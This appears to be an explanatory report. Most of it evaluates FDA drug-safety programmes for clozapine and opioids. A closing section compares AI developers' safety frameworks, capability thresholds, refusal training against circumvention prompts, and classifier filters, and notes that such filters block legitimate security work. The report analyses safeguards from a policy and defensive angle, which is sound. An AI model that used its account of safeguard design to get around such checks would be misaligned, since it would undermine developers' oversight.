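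A blood test can detect neutropenia before the patient feels ill, giving the doctor time to stop the drug. By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, 19 of 585 patients with severe neutropenia had died, or about 3%. In a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA (2024) treated this as evidence that testing saves lives. It probably does, but the fall in the death rate from 35% before routine testing to 3% overstates the effect. Doctors used to find the condition mostly when a patient fell ill, whereas weekly tests also detect it in people who would have recovered without anyone noticing.

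This evidence supports the blood test itself. The American programme also required a reported result before a pharmacy could dispense the drug, and nobody knows how much more harm that requirement prevented. In 2015 the FDA merged six company registries into a single REMS, covering about 50,000 prescribers and 28,000 pharmacies. The new system had so many technical faults that patients lost access to their medicine, and the agency put off enforcing the rules. It never enforced the requirement that a patient's latest blood count be current, and from November 2021 it did not enforce the enrolment or certification requirements either.

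The registry's data were also too poor to show what the programme had achieved. Some users typed a neutrophil count as 8 where the system expected 8,000, and the number of patients with apparent severe neutropenia jumped to 5,467, from at most 241 in any earlier reporting period. Doctors recorded harm from low neutrophil counts in 319 patients in one reporting period and 390 in another, but the manufacturers could give an outcome for only seven.

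The FDA therefore commissioned studies from outside the programme. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital matched 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number starting olanzapine, a similar drug with a much lower risk of neutropenia. In the first six months, hospital stays mainly due to neutropenia were about 12 times as frequent on clozapine (confidence interval 1.6 to 94), though still rare, at 2.2 per 1,000 patient-years. The study confirmed the danger, but the researchers did not check which patients had followed the programme's rules.

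The label calls for about four blood tests a month in the first half-year, but patients had far fewer. In claims from Sentinel, the FDA's surveillance system, the median among patients with any recorded test was already only 2.3 under the old registries (before October 2015), then 2.1 through the end of 2019 and 1.6 from 2020 to April 2023. The share of patients with no recorded test rose from 16% to 22%. Looser enforcement may have contributed to the decline, but so did the pandemic, when the FDA allowed doctors to skip tests if they judged that best.

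Despite the missed tests, few patients died of neutropenia. An FDA (2024) addendum describes 6,488 patients who started clozapine in the Veterans Affairs health system between late 1999 and 2023. About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year. Among the patients who died within six months of their last dose, reviewers found that neutropenia from clozapine definitely caused one death and might have contributed to another. These patients were tested more regularly than those in the Sentinel data, and nearly 90% were men, so the result may not hold for other patients.

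### When the safety measure does the harm

The clozapine programme could block a patient's prescription because of a missing form as well as a dangerous blood count. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would have gone without clozapine if the system had required a current count, although many of them may have had a normal result that nobody had entered. They later estimated that full enforcement could delay or prevent treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year.

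Interrupting clozapine can be dangerous, because psychosis can return when a patient stops abruptly, and after a gap the patient has to restart on a lower dose. The drug also reduces suicidal behaviour. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine made a serious suicide attempt or went into hospital to prevent one within two years, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine. The difference is 80 patients in every 1,000, whereas about 4 in 1,000 of the veterans developed severe neutropenia in their first year, and most of those recovered. The comparison is rough, because the trial recruited patients at high risk and a late form more often delays treatment than ends it. Still, a programme that kept even a small share of such patients off the drug could do more harm than it prevented.

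The programme also excluded people who were in no danger. Some healthy people, many of them of African descent, naturally have low neutrophil counts. Until the FDA created separate cut-offs for them in 2015, the standard ones kept many from starting clozapine or made them stop.

The amount of treatment lost is uncertain. About 142,000 Americans filled clozapine prescriptions at outpatient pharmacies in 2016 and about 147,000 in 2023, so outpatient use did not collapse, but these totals would not reveal interruptions in treatment. Perhaps a million Americans have schizophrenia that other drugs do not control, so most people who might benefit from clozapine do not take it. The programme may be one reason, but clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and blocked bowels, and many patients struggle to find psychiatric care.

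In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14–1 both on whether safe use still depended on reporting and checking blood counts through the programme and on whether it depended on the programme's training. Healio (2024) reported that the same psychiatrist, Walter Dunn, dissented both times. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach", according to Psychiatric News (2024).

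The FDA (2025) formally removed the programme on 13 June 2025, saying that it was no longer necessary and might prevent access to treatment. The agency had not concluded that clozapine was safer than before. It still advises doctors to test patients' blood on the same schedule, and the warning about neutropenia remains on the label.

### The burden on patients and doctors

Restrictions delay and complicate treatment even for patients who get the drug. Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 63 patients and carers about four tightly restricted drugs, and 34 of them had struggled to obtain the medicine for reasons other than insurance. One patient waited almost a month for the forms and a certified pharmacy. Another could not get infusions without changing doctors, because theirs had not joined the programme. About a third thought the programme existed to benefit the company or the doctor. Others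 found it reassuring, and some said close monitoring had made them more willing to take the drug. The study included only people who had taken one of the drugs or cared for someone who had, so it left out people who gave up before starting.

Doctors had similarly mixed views. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 prescribers of the same four drugs. Most thought the programmes had little effect on their practice, because they would have warned and tested patients anyway. One pointed out that the paperwork recorded whether a test had been done, but not whether it had been done properly. All but three of the doctors worked at academic medical centres. Several thought the programmes were more useful to doctors who rarely treat the disease, so the programmes may do the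 most good in practices that researchers seldom study.

In a national survey for the FDA, 60% of the 196 clozapine prescribers who responded reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests, but 68% thought the requirement's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The advisers were much more critical of the requirement. The survey left out doctors who had stopped prescribing clozapine or had never started, and they may well have been the least satisfied.

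The FDA weighed the same kind of burden when it ended the programmes for CAR-T cancer therapies in June 2025. Hospitals had by then learned to recognise and treat the main side effects, and the FDA (2025) expected the change to help rural patients in particular. It also noted that reports of those side effects had remained stable, but the programmes were in force at the time, so the reports are little guide to what happens without them. The companies must still follow patients for 15 years to look for later cancers.

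### Where restrictions have the best chance

The results are easiest to trust where the harm is a single event that a test can detect and the cause is known. Severe neutropenia affects only 3 to 7 people per million in the general population each year, so a case in someone who has just started clozapine almost certainly comes from the drug. Overdoses have so many causes that when they fell after an opioid programme began, researchers could not attribute the fall to the programme. But a programme that targets one harm can miss others. Only 3% of the American death reports involving clozapine that the FDA reviewed mentioned neutropenia. Nearly half listed no cause, and blood tests may have prevented some neutropenia deaths, but patients also die of the drug's other effects, which the clozapine programme did not address.

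A checkpoint before each dispensing helps if it checks the right thing. Thalidomide patients need a negative pregnancy test result before each supply, whereas bosentan patients only had to say they had taken a test. iPLEDGE also requires a test result, but neither it nor the thalidomide programme can check whether patients use contraception. The FDA does not require a checkpoint for every drug that can harm a fetus. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* found 11 programmes aimed at birth defects, and those for the transplant drug mycophenolate and the weight-loss drug Qsymia only made recommendations.

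A programme with few patients is easier to run, and its failures are easier to investigate. The thalidomide registry had about 6,000 women who could become pregnant over six years, and Uhl and colleagues could account for every positive pregnancy test. The clozapine programme had 149,000 active patients, many of whom needed a blood test every week, and an ordinary data-entry mistake produced thousands of false alarms that the manufacturers were still trying to correct in 2024. So many women take isotretinoin that even a low failure rate leaves hundreds of pregnancies exposed to the drug each year.

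The consequences of wrongly blocking a prescription matter just as much. Someone who misses a month of isotretinoin has acne for a little longer, but someone who misses clozapine may end up in hospital. The clozapine programme eventually let pharmacists dispense the drug when the doctor's form was late, provided they had seen a recent, acceptable blood count. They could do this up to three times a year for each outpatient. That exception and a temporary one for patients who had not yet enrolled gave 64,208 patients access to clozapine.

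## Do regulators find out whether the measures work, and act when they do not?

Regulators often find out late that a measure is failing, and take even longer to act. The maker of a drug with a REMS must send the FDA regular assessments of the programme, so the agency should learn within a year or two if the programme is failing and be able to demand changes. That did not happen with two programmes for opioid painkillers that the FDA approved in 2011 and 2012, when American opioid prescribing was peaking. Outsiders know a good deal about both programmes because researchers used freedom of information law to get thousands of pages of FDA files.

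### Fast-acting fentanyl

The FDA has approved fast-acting fentanyl lozenges, tablets, films and sprays for cancer patients who take opioids around the clock but still have sudden attacks of severe pain. These drugs are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and any dose can fatally slow the breathing of someone who is not used to opioids. The label therefore limits them to opioid-tolerant patients, who have taken at least 60 milligrams of morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer.

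The safety programme, which began in March 2012, required doctors and pharmacists to train and enrol, patients to sign an agreement about the risks, and distributors to ship only to enrolled pharmacies. But it did not require proof that a patient was opioid-tolerant. At first, the doctor had to sign a statement that the patient was. After the manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgment, the FDA replaced that statement with one saying that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant.

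Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, reviewed 4,877 pages of documents from the first five years of an FDA programme for drugs that only opioid-tolerant patients should take. For most of that time the manufacturers judged the programme by surveys. The results looked good against the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to count as adequate. After a year, 87% of doctors and 86% of pharmacists knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, and 91% of patients knew that only opioid-tolerant people should take them.

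These surveys were weak evidence even of what people knew. The manufacturers paid doctors $125 to take part and stopped collecting answers at about 300 from each group. Over five years, they heard from about 6% of the doctors and 4% of the pharmacists they contacted. Some of the rest may have been too slow to answer before the cutoff, but nobody checked whether those who answered were better informed than those who did not.

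The results from insurance claims were much worse. Of 25,322 patients in the manufacturers' 48-month report, 12,916 (51%) had not filled enough opioid prescriptions just before receiving the drugs to count as tolerant. A year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. Claims can miss opioids that a patient received in hospital or paid for in cash, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. But the programme was supposed to keep these patients off the drugs, so the result would be acceptable only if the method were badly wrong.

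Doctors can know a rule and still break it. In the 48-month survey, 34% said they prescribed the drugs for chronic pain in patients without cancer, a use the FDA had never approved. Their main reasons were that the drugs worked well or quickly, or that other drugs had failed. More training on what the label says would probably not have changed their minds. The FDA had earlier wondered whether such doctors didn't know what the label said or disagreed with it, but it had to ask the manufacturers twice before they added the question to the survey.

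The manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove a doctor who prescribed to a patient without tolerance. In 2014 the FDA asked them to track such cases. They reported none that year or in any later year covered by the documents, although their 48-month report included almost 13,000 patients who appeared to lack tolerance. They also reported removing no doctor for inappropriate prescribing. They had looked for violations in calls to the programme, voluntary reports and the programme's own database, where a doctor who kept quiet was unlikely to show up.

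According to Rollman and colleagues, changes generally came only after the FDA had taken eight to ten months to respond to a report. The FDA usually responded by asking for more data. It asked for the claims analysis in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began, and for a more detailed one in November 2016. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives, and asked for further analysis.

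### Why another study found an improvement

A second group of researchers, one of whom worked at the FDA, reached a more favourable conclusion. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*, used claims from 2010 to 2014 from Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. They projected forward the trend in prescribing from before the programme and compared it with what doctors prescribed after the programme began.

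Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share dropped by about 6 percentage points when the programme began, then kept falling by about 2% a month. If the trend held, it would have been around 10% by the end of 2014.

The two studies mostly differ in whom they counted as tolerant. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if their average daily dose had been high enough over any one of five periods, from the past week to the past 90 days. The manufacturers required at least seven continuous days at a sufficient dose immediately before the fentanyl prescription. A patient who had taken morphine for two months but was three days late with a refill could count as tolerant in the first study but not in the second.

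The two analyses also covered different patients. The manufacturers used commercial claims, whereas 79% of the fentanyl prescriptions in the Medicare data went to people under 65, who usually qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure. The manufacturers' figures also had no baseline from before 2012. The share of patients at risk could have fallen a long way and still been far too high.

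*Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* also found high figures, as the manufacturers' analysis had. It examined 153,385 episodes in which patients used opioids labelled only for people with opioid tolerance, including some long-acting ones. More than half of the patients showed no sign of tolerance in their insurance claims or medical records.

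The Medicare data also show that total prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl fell by 27% when the programme began. Opioid prescriptions in general did not change, so the programme probably caused the drop. But prescriptions fell as much for patients with cancer, for whom the FDA had approved the drugs, as for patients without it. From about a year into the programme, prescriptions rose by 2% a month, and by the end of 2014 they were close to their old level, even though fewer doctors were writing them.

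That rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. In May 2019 a federal jury convicted executives of its manufacturer of bribing doctors to prescribe it for unapproved uses. Reports had also described the company helping doctors and patients with the safety programme's paperwork. The FDA had left the programme to companies that earned more when doctors prescribed more, and at least one of them was working against the programme's purpose.

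Neither study can show how many overdoses the programme prevented. The FDA looked at 20 years of reported harms and found that abuse and other serious outcomes increased relative to prescriptions after the programme started. That is discouraging, though growing alarm about opioids may also have led people to report more harms.

In March 2019 the FDA announced that doctors would have to document a patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and manufacturers would have to enrol patients in a registry that records overdoses and other serious harms. These measures resemble the checks thalidomide patients had faced since 1998. In *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*, Fleischman told Psychiatric News that the agency was responding to data several years old and that nobody should have to wait seven years once a programme is seen to be failing.

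### Long-acting opioids

The second programme covered long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone and morphine, which far more people take. It was also much looser, because manufacturers had to pay for courses on safe prescribing but doctors did not have to attend them. The FDA wanted 60% of the 320,000 clinicians who prescribed these drugs to take a course within four years. By 2016, 88,316 (27.6%) had done so.

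*Evaluation of the Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Heyward, Olson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 9,739 pages of FDA documents and found that neither the FDA nor the manufacturers could tell whether the opioid prescribing programme had reduced harm. In its third- and fourth-year reviews, the FDA had enough data to judge only two of the programme's eight measures of success: how many people had taken a course, and whether the courses followed the FDA's outline. The six it could not judge included prescribing, overdoses and patients' access to pain relief.

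The manufacturers collected data on some of these measures. Clinicians who had taken a course answered about 85% of survey questions correctly, compared with 80% for those who had not. But the manufacturers had recruited the two groups differently and had not tested anyone before the course. In one survey, a third of the group classed as untrained said they had been trained.

Prescriptions for long-acting opioids fell by 6.9% after the programme began, but they were already falling before then. Prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which had no such programme at the time, fell by 15.6%. Fatal overdoses involving long-acting opioids also fell, in national data and in Florida, Oregon and Washington, but states and federal agencies were also trying to reduce opioid deaths in many other ways in the same years.

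A better study could have compared doctors' prescribing before and after they took a course, using doctors who had not yet taken one as a comparison group. Researchers would have needed to know which doctors took a course and when. The FDA suggested studies like this after the third year and later raised the idea of a randomised experiment. By the time of the FDA's 2017 review, the manufacturers had not carried out the studies it had asked for.

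The FDA was partly to blame for the delay. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the FDA's parent health department, found in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) that the FDA took a year to review the manufacturers' third annual assessment, twice its target. The manufacturers received the FDA's criticism in July 2016 and had to submit their next assessment five weeks later, so they used the same inadequate methods again. The FDA then held back its comments on that assessment until it had also reviewed the following one.

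In 2018 the FDA changed the programme's goal from reducing addiction, overdose and death to educating health workers and informing patients. The new goal is easier to assess because the agency can measure whether training took place, but a programme can now meet it without preventing any overdoses. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had recommended in 2016 that the training be compulsory. The agency kept it voluntary because it feared that requiring it would burden doctors and make it harder for patients to get pain relief.

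Outside researchers could do little to speed up the process. The group that studied the long-acting opioids asked for the documents in September 2012, and the FDA released the first of them in May 2018. Heyward and colleagues want the agency to publish such assessments automatically, with only the most sensitive commercial details removed, and to publish a plan for evaluating each programme when the programme starts.

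### What the FDA could do about it

As of September 2019, the FDA had not found any manufacturer in violation of either opioid programme. It told the HHS Office of Inspector General that a programme can miss its goals because of unforeseen circumstances, through no fault of the company, and that the FDA would normally modify the programme in that case. A manufacturer can offer all the courses, send all the letters and file all its reports on time while patients continue to overdose.

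The inspector general thought the FDA's penalties were impractical for simple violations and warned that they could keep the drug from patients who need it. It recommended that the FDA seek a quicker way to fine companies, for example when one makes no real effort to hand over data it already has.

The FDA also had trouble telling which company to blame. All makers of fast-acting fentanyl shared one programme, which saved doctors and pharmacists from dealing with several, but they also pooled their data. After five years, the agency still could not tell whether a single product was responsible for the unapproved prescribing and had to ask for separate figures.

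The inspector general made four recommendations on the opioid programmes and had closed all of them by March 2025, according to HHS Office of Inspector General records. It accepted an alternative to compulsory training. It marked the recommendation on fines as implemented, but that recommendation only asked the FDA to seek the power to impose them, so this does not mean that Congress granted that power.

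### Beyond opioids

The opioid programmes were unusually hard to evaluate, because so much else was affecting opioid use at the time. But an earlier review of 49 programmes found similar problems. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2013) examined the latest company assessment of each programme and the FDA's review of it. It did not judge the programmes, so the table shows the FDA's conclusions, grouped by the strictest part of each programme.

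| FDA's conclusion | Medication guide | Communication plan | Elements to assure safe use | All programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Did not meet all goals | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Could not tell | 4 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| Reached no finding | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 19 | 49 |

The FDA was satisfied with only one of the 19 programmes for the most dangerous drugs, but the other 18 may still have protected patients. Programmes that missed their goals usually did so because patients or doctors knew too little about the risk, and a pharmacy's check can protect a patient who has never read the leaflet. The FDA could not judge some of the programmes, three of them because they were too new.

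Missing information was a more common obstacle. Of the 49 company assessments, 23 lacked something the FDA had asked for, such as the number of pharmacies barred for breaking the rules. The FDA's reviewers recommended telling the company about the gap in only six of those cases. The agency could have done little more than ask, because it had the legal power to enforce the safety programme but not the assessment plan, which sets out the evidence the company should collect on whether the programme works.

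Problems that the FDA identified tended to persist. The investigators could compare two successive reviews for eleven programmes. Of the 22 deficiencies these reviews covered, 19 were still there the second time. The agency discussed changes with the companies behind 16 of the 21 programmes that had missed their goals. It had taken no enforcement action over late or incomplete assessments since the system began in 2008.

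Federal law requires the FDA to evaluate the strictest measures for at least one drug every year. By the end of 2011 it had done so once, for isotretinoin. The agency said it had been busy setting up the system and that programmes need time to run before anyone can evaluate them.

These figures are old, and Congress has since required every assessment to address each of the programme's goals. But the HHS Office of Inspector General did not close its recommendations on timely reviews and enforceable assessment plans until 31 March 2025, twelve years after making them.

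The number of programmes the FDA has ended is not good evidence that it learns from results. It approved 199 programmes between 2008 and 2011 and had dropped 100 of them by the end of that period, but 92 of those 100 consisted of a medication guide and a timetable for assessments. The FDA had decided that most such guides did not need to be part of a safety programme, and pharmacies could keep handing them out. It had ended only one programme with elements to assure safe use.

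### The European record

In Europe, many of the studies that companies must run on their additional safety measures are inconclusive too. *Review of studies evaluating effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Grupstra, Goedecke and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 such studies that the European Medicines Agency assessed between 2016 and 2021. Nearly 40% were inconclusive. Of the rest, 80% found the measures effective, which is about half of all the studies.

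A rating of "effective" often did not mean that a measure had been shown to reduce harm to patients. About two-thirds of the studies set out to measure what health workers knew about a measure and how they acted on it. Three-quarters used a cross-sectional design, which looks at people at a single point in time. Such a survey can show that doctors recognise a warning card, but not whether they knew as much before the card existed or whether fewer patients came to harm. Grupstra and colleagues found only minor differences between the inconclusive studies and the rest, so there is still no simple known way to avoid inconclusive results.

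A company can also decide what counts as success after it has seen the results. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) found 19 completed or ongoing evaluations in the EU's public register of studies. Half of the 42 indicators they used came out as successful, but most of the evaluations had set no threshold for success in advance. Without one, a company and a critic can disagree about whether 60% of doctors answering correctly is a success. Several of the reviewers worked for the drug company Bayer, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of the industry's studies.

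Some evaluations do give a clear answer. Cilostazol, a drug for leg pain caused by narrowed arteries, can be dangerous for people with certain heart conditions, and European regulators restricted its use. *Effectiveness of risk minimization measures for the use of cilostazol* compared patient records in Britain, Spain, Sweden and Germany before and after the restrictions. Doctors prescribed the drug much less afterwards, gave it to fewer people with the newly listed heart conditions, and combined it less often with medicines that interact with it. The researchers had a baseline and could see what doctors prescribed without asking them. But use had begun to fall in some countries while regulators were still reviewing the drug, so the final restrictions cannot explain the whole decline.

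European regulators rarely withdraw an additional measure. This is understandable, because a regulator who removes a useful warning may be blamed for the next injury, while few people notice the drawbacks of keeping a useless one. As a result, an inconclusive study usually changes nothing, and doctors who receive cards and checklists for many drugs may pay less attention to each.

### Do companies finish the studies they owe?

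The FDA also orders companies to carry out studies after approval, and the statistics on how often they do so appear to conflict. The agency's yearly reports, including the one for fiscal 2024, show that companies fulfil only a small share of their outstanding studies in any one year. But in July 2026 Siebert and colleagues found completed studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs they examined.

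The yearly share is low largely because it compares the studies that companies finish in one year with all the studies still open, including some that the FDA ordered a few months earlier and some that are not due for years. Suppose the FDA orders 100 studies every year and each takes six years. Eventually 600 studies will be open and companies will finish 100 of them a year. The yearly rate will be only 17%, although companies complete every study on schedule. A count by drug instead measures whether companies eventually finish the work. It can also give a higher rate than a count by study if one drug has several studies outstanding and the researchers count the drug as complete after the first.

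Jerry Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine who studies drug safety, objects that the deadlines are lenient. A company given eight years to answer a safety question can meet its deadline and still leave doctors without an answer for most of the years in which they prescribe the drug. High completion rates show that companies eventually do the work, but not that the answers arrive when they are most useful.

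Long-acting opioids are an extreme example. In 2013 the FDA ordered their makers to study how often patients on long-term treatment misused the drugs, became addicted, overdosed or died. The agency's advisers met on 5 May 2025 to discuss the findings (McAninch, 2025, *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape*). By then opioid prescribing had been falling for more than a decade, and illegally made fentanyl had long been the main cause of overdose deaths.

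### Measuring activity or measuring harm

Evaluators distinguish process measures, which record whether people received, understood and followed a safety measure, from outcome measures, which record whether fewer patients were harmed. Companies tend to report process measures because these are quick to collect and mostly within the company's control, whereas outcomes take longer to measure and have many other causes.

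Process measures are still useful, particularly for finding out where a programme fails. A course can prevent overdoses only if doctors take it, learn something, and prescribe differently to patients who would otherwise have been harmed. The long-acting opioid programme failed at the first step because most prescribers never took a course. The fentanyl programme failed at a later step. The doctors who answered its surveys knew the rule, but many patients without tolerance still received the drug. Claims data could have revealed this years earlier, but a survey of doctors' knowledge could not have.

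Some process measures are close enough to the harm to stand in for it, but the number of letters a company has sent is a much poorer guide. If a drug is dangerous only for people without opioid tolerance, researchers can gauge the danger well by counting how many such people receive it, without waiting for deaths. They can do the same with cilostazol by counting the patients with heart disease who receive it.

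The FDA's answer to these problems is the logic model that Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato described in 2025. People designing a programme write down each step by which it is supposed to reduce harm, from the materials and training to changes in behaviour and in patients' health, and choose a measure for each step. Under this model, the designers of the programme for fast-acting fentanyl would have had to decide before March 2012 how to find out whether patients were opioid-tolerant, instead of turning to insurance claims in 2015.

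A logic model cannot supply a baseline that nobody recorded or separate a programme's effect from other changes in the same years. It also does not specify how bad a result must be before the regulator has to act. The FDA and the manufacturers had set a pass mark for the fentanyl surveys but no limit on the share of patients without tolerance. When the claims showed that share was 51%, no rule required either of them to do more than produce another report.

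## What do AI developers already put in place before releasing a more capable model?

Companies that build frontier models have tried to decide in advance, in their safety frameworks, which test results should make them act. A company tests a new model and compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels at which the framework calls for stronger mitigations. If the model reaches a threshold, the company either applies those mitigations or holds the model back. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards on how people use a model, but only nine set capability thresholds and only nine gave conditions for stopping a release.

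### Testing a model against a threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the lowest threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so companies use indirect tests. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by measuring how much it helped novices and how well it answered questions about laboratory work.

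The test has to measure the most a model can do. After release, users will give the model extra tools and more computing time, and a model tested without them will look weaker than it is. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared addressed this problem. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of the company's policy, including tests that left out basic techniques such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

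Models also improve between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic once tried to keep a measured safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but gave it up because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely.

Even a careful test may not show which side of the threshold a model is on. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell without more study whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological weapons threshold, which it had ruled out for every earlier model. It released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. These protections, known as ASL-3, included filters aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security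 around the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day without them.

Anthropic could launch Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it had started work on them early. It had published its plans for them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. Without that preparation, it would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with weaker safeguards. Anthropic now counts the pressure to prepare as one of the successes of its early policy.

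OpenAI has faced a similar uncertainty about hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

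On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. OpenAI had said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, but it published the full safety report only at launch.

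### What three companies promise

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document relating its practices to new laws, but it still calls the older framework the foundation. Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and Google DeepMind's in April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research and loss of human control |
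| Needed before release | For weapons, protections at least as strong as ASL-3; a published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A review that finds the remaining risk acceptable, with a written safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An "appropriate governance function" |
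| If rivals are less careful | No promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone | May adjust its requirements | May count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to accept the risk |

None of the three companies' frameworks requires it to get outside permission. Anthropic comes closest to an outside check. An external reviewer must examine its risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. But the reviewer can only criticise. It has 30 days to comment after receiving the report, and the company may have already decided by then.

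Google DeepMind is the least clear about who is responsible. Its framework never identifies the "governance function" that approves a release, and the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section on governance thin. OpenAI is clearer about who decides than about the standard they must apply. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the company hasn't committed to much. Two executives could read the same test results and disagree about whether a risk was "sufficiently" minimised without either breaking the policy.

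Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, which none of the company's four thresholds cover. The decision was cautious, but nobody could have predicted it from the thresholds. A company may therefore do more than its framework suggests, as well as less.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its promise to delay a model that could automate AI research now applies only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors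 have strong safeguards.

In 2025, OpenAI allowed a similar exception. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model adds little danger if a public model is just as capable and less well protected.

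Each company's reasoning makes sense on its own, since a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But together, the exceptions can lower every developer's standards. One careless release gives the other developers grounds to weaken their safeguards, and those weaker safeguards become the standard for the next comparison. If the careless developer released open weights, the others can use that justification indefinitely, because nobody can withdraw the model. Anthropic has at least made its exception harder to use quietly. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must publish its analysis of them, and both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

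Google DeepMind allows two further exceptions. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers usually start by training the model to refuse prohibited requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse roughly one in twelve of these requests, and no company would want to rely on refusals alone for a model that can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

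Filters can catch some of what the model fails to refuse. Anthropic's plan for ASL-3 had one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. The second updates its score as the model writes, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. A slower check afterwards can be more thorough. In one version of the plan, a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The company retrains the classifiers on any new attack method it discovers.

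Filters also block legitimate work. People whose job is to find and fix security flaws are the most likely to trigger a hacking filter. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more trouble than it wanted for users, including some whose work has no obvious connection to security.

Account checks are meant to help these users. OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to other defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic planned to judge applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. Such checks let a company keep strict filters for the public while giving approved users the capability, but much of the risk then depends on how well the company vets applicants.

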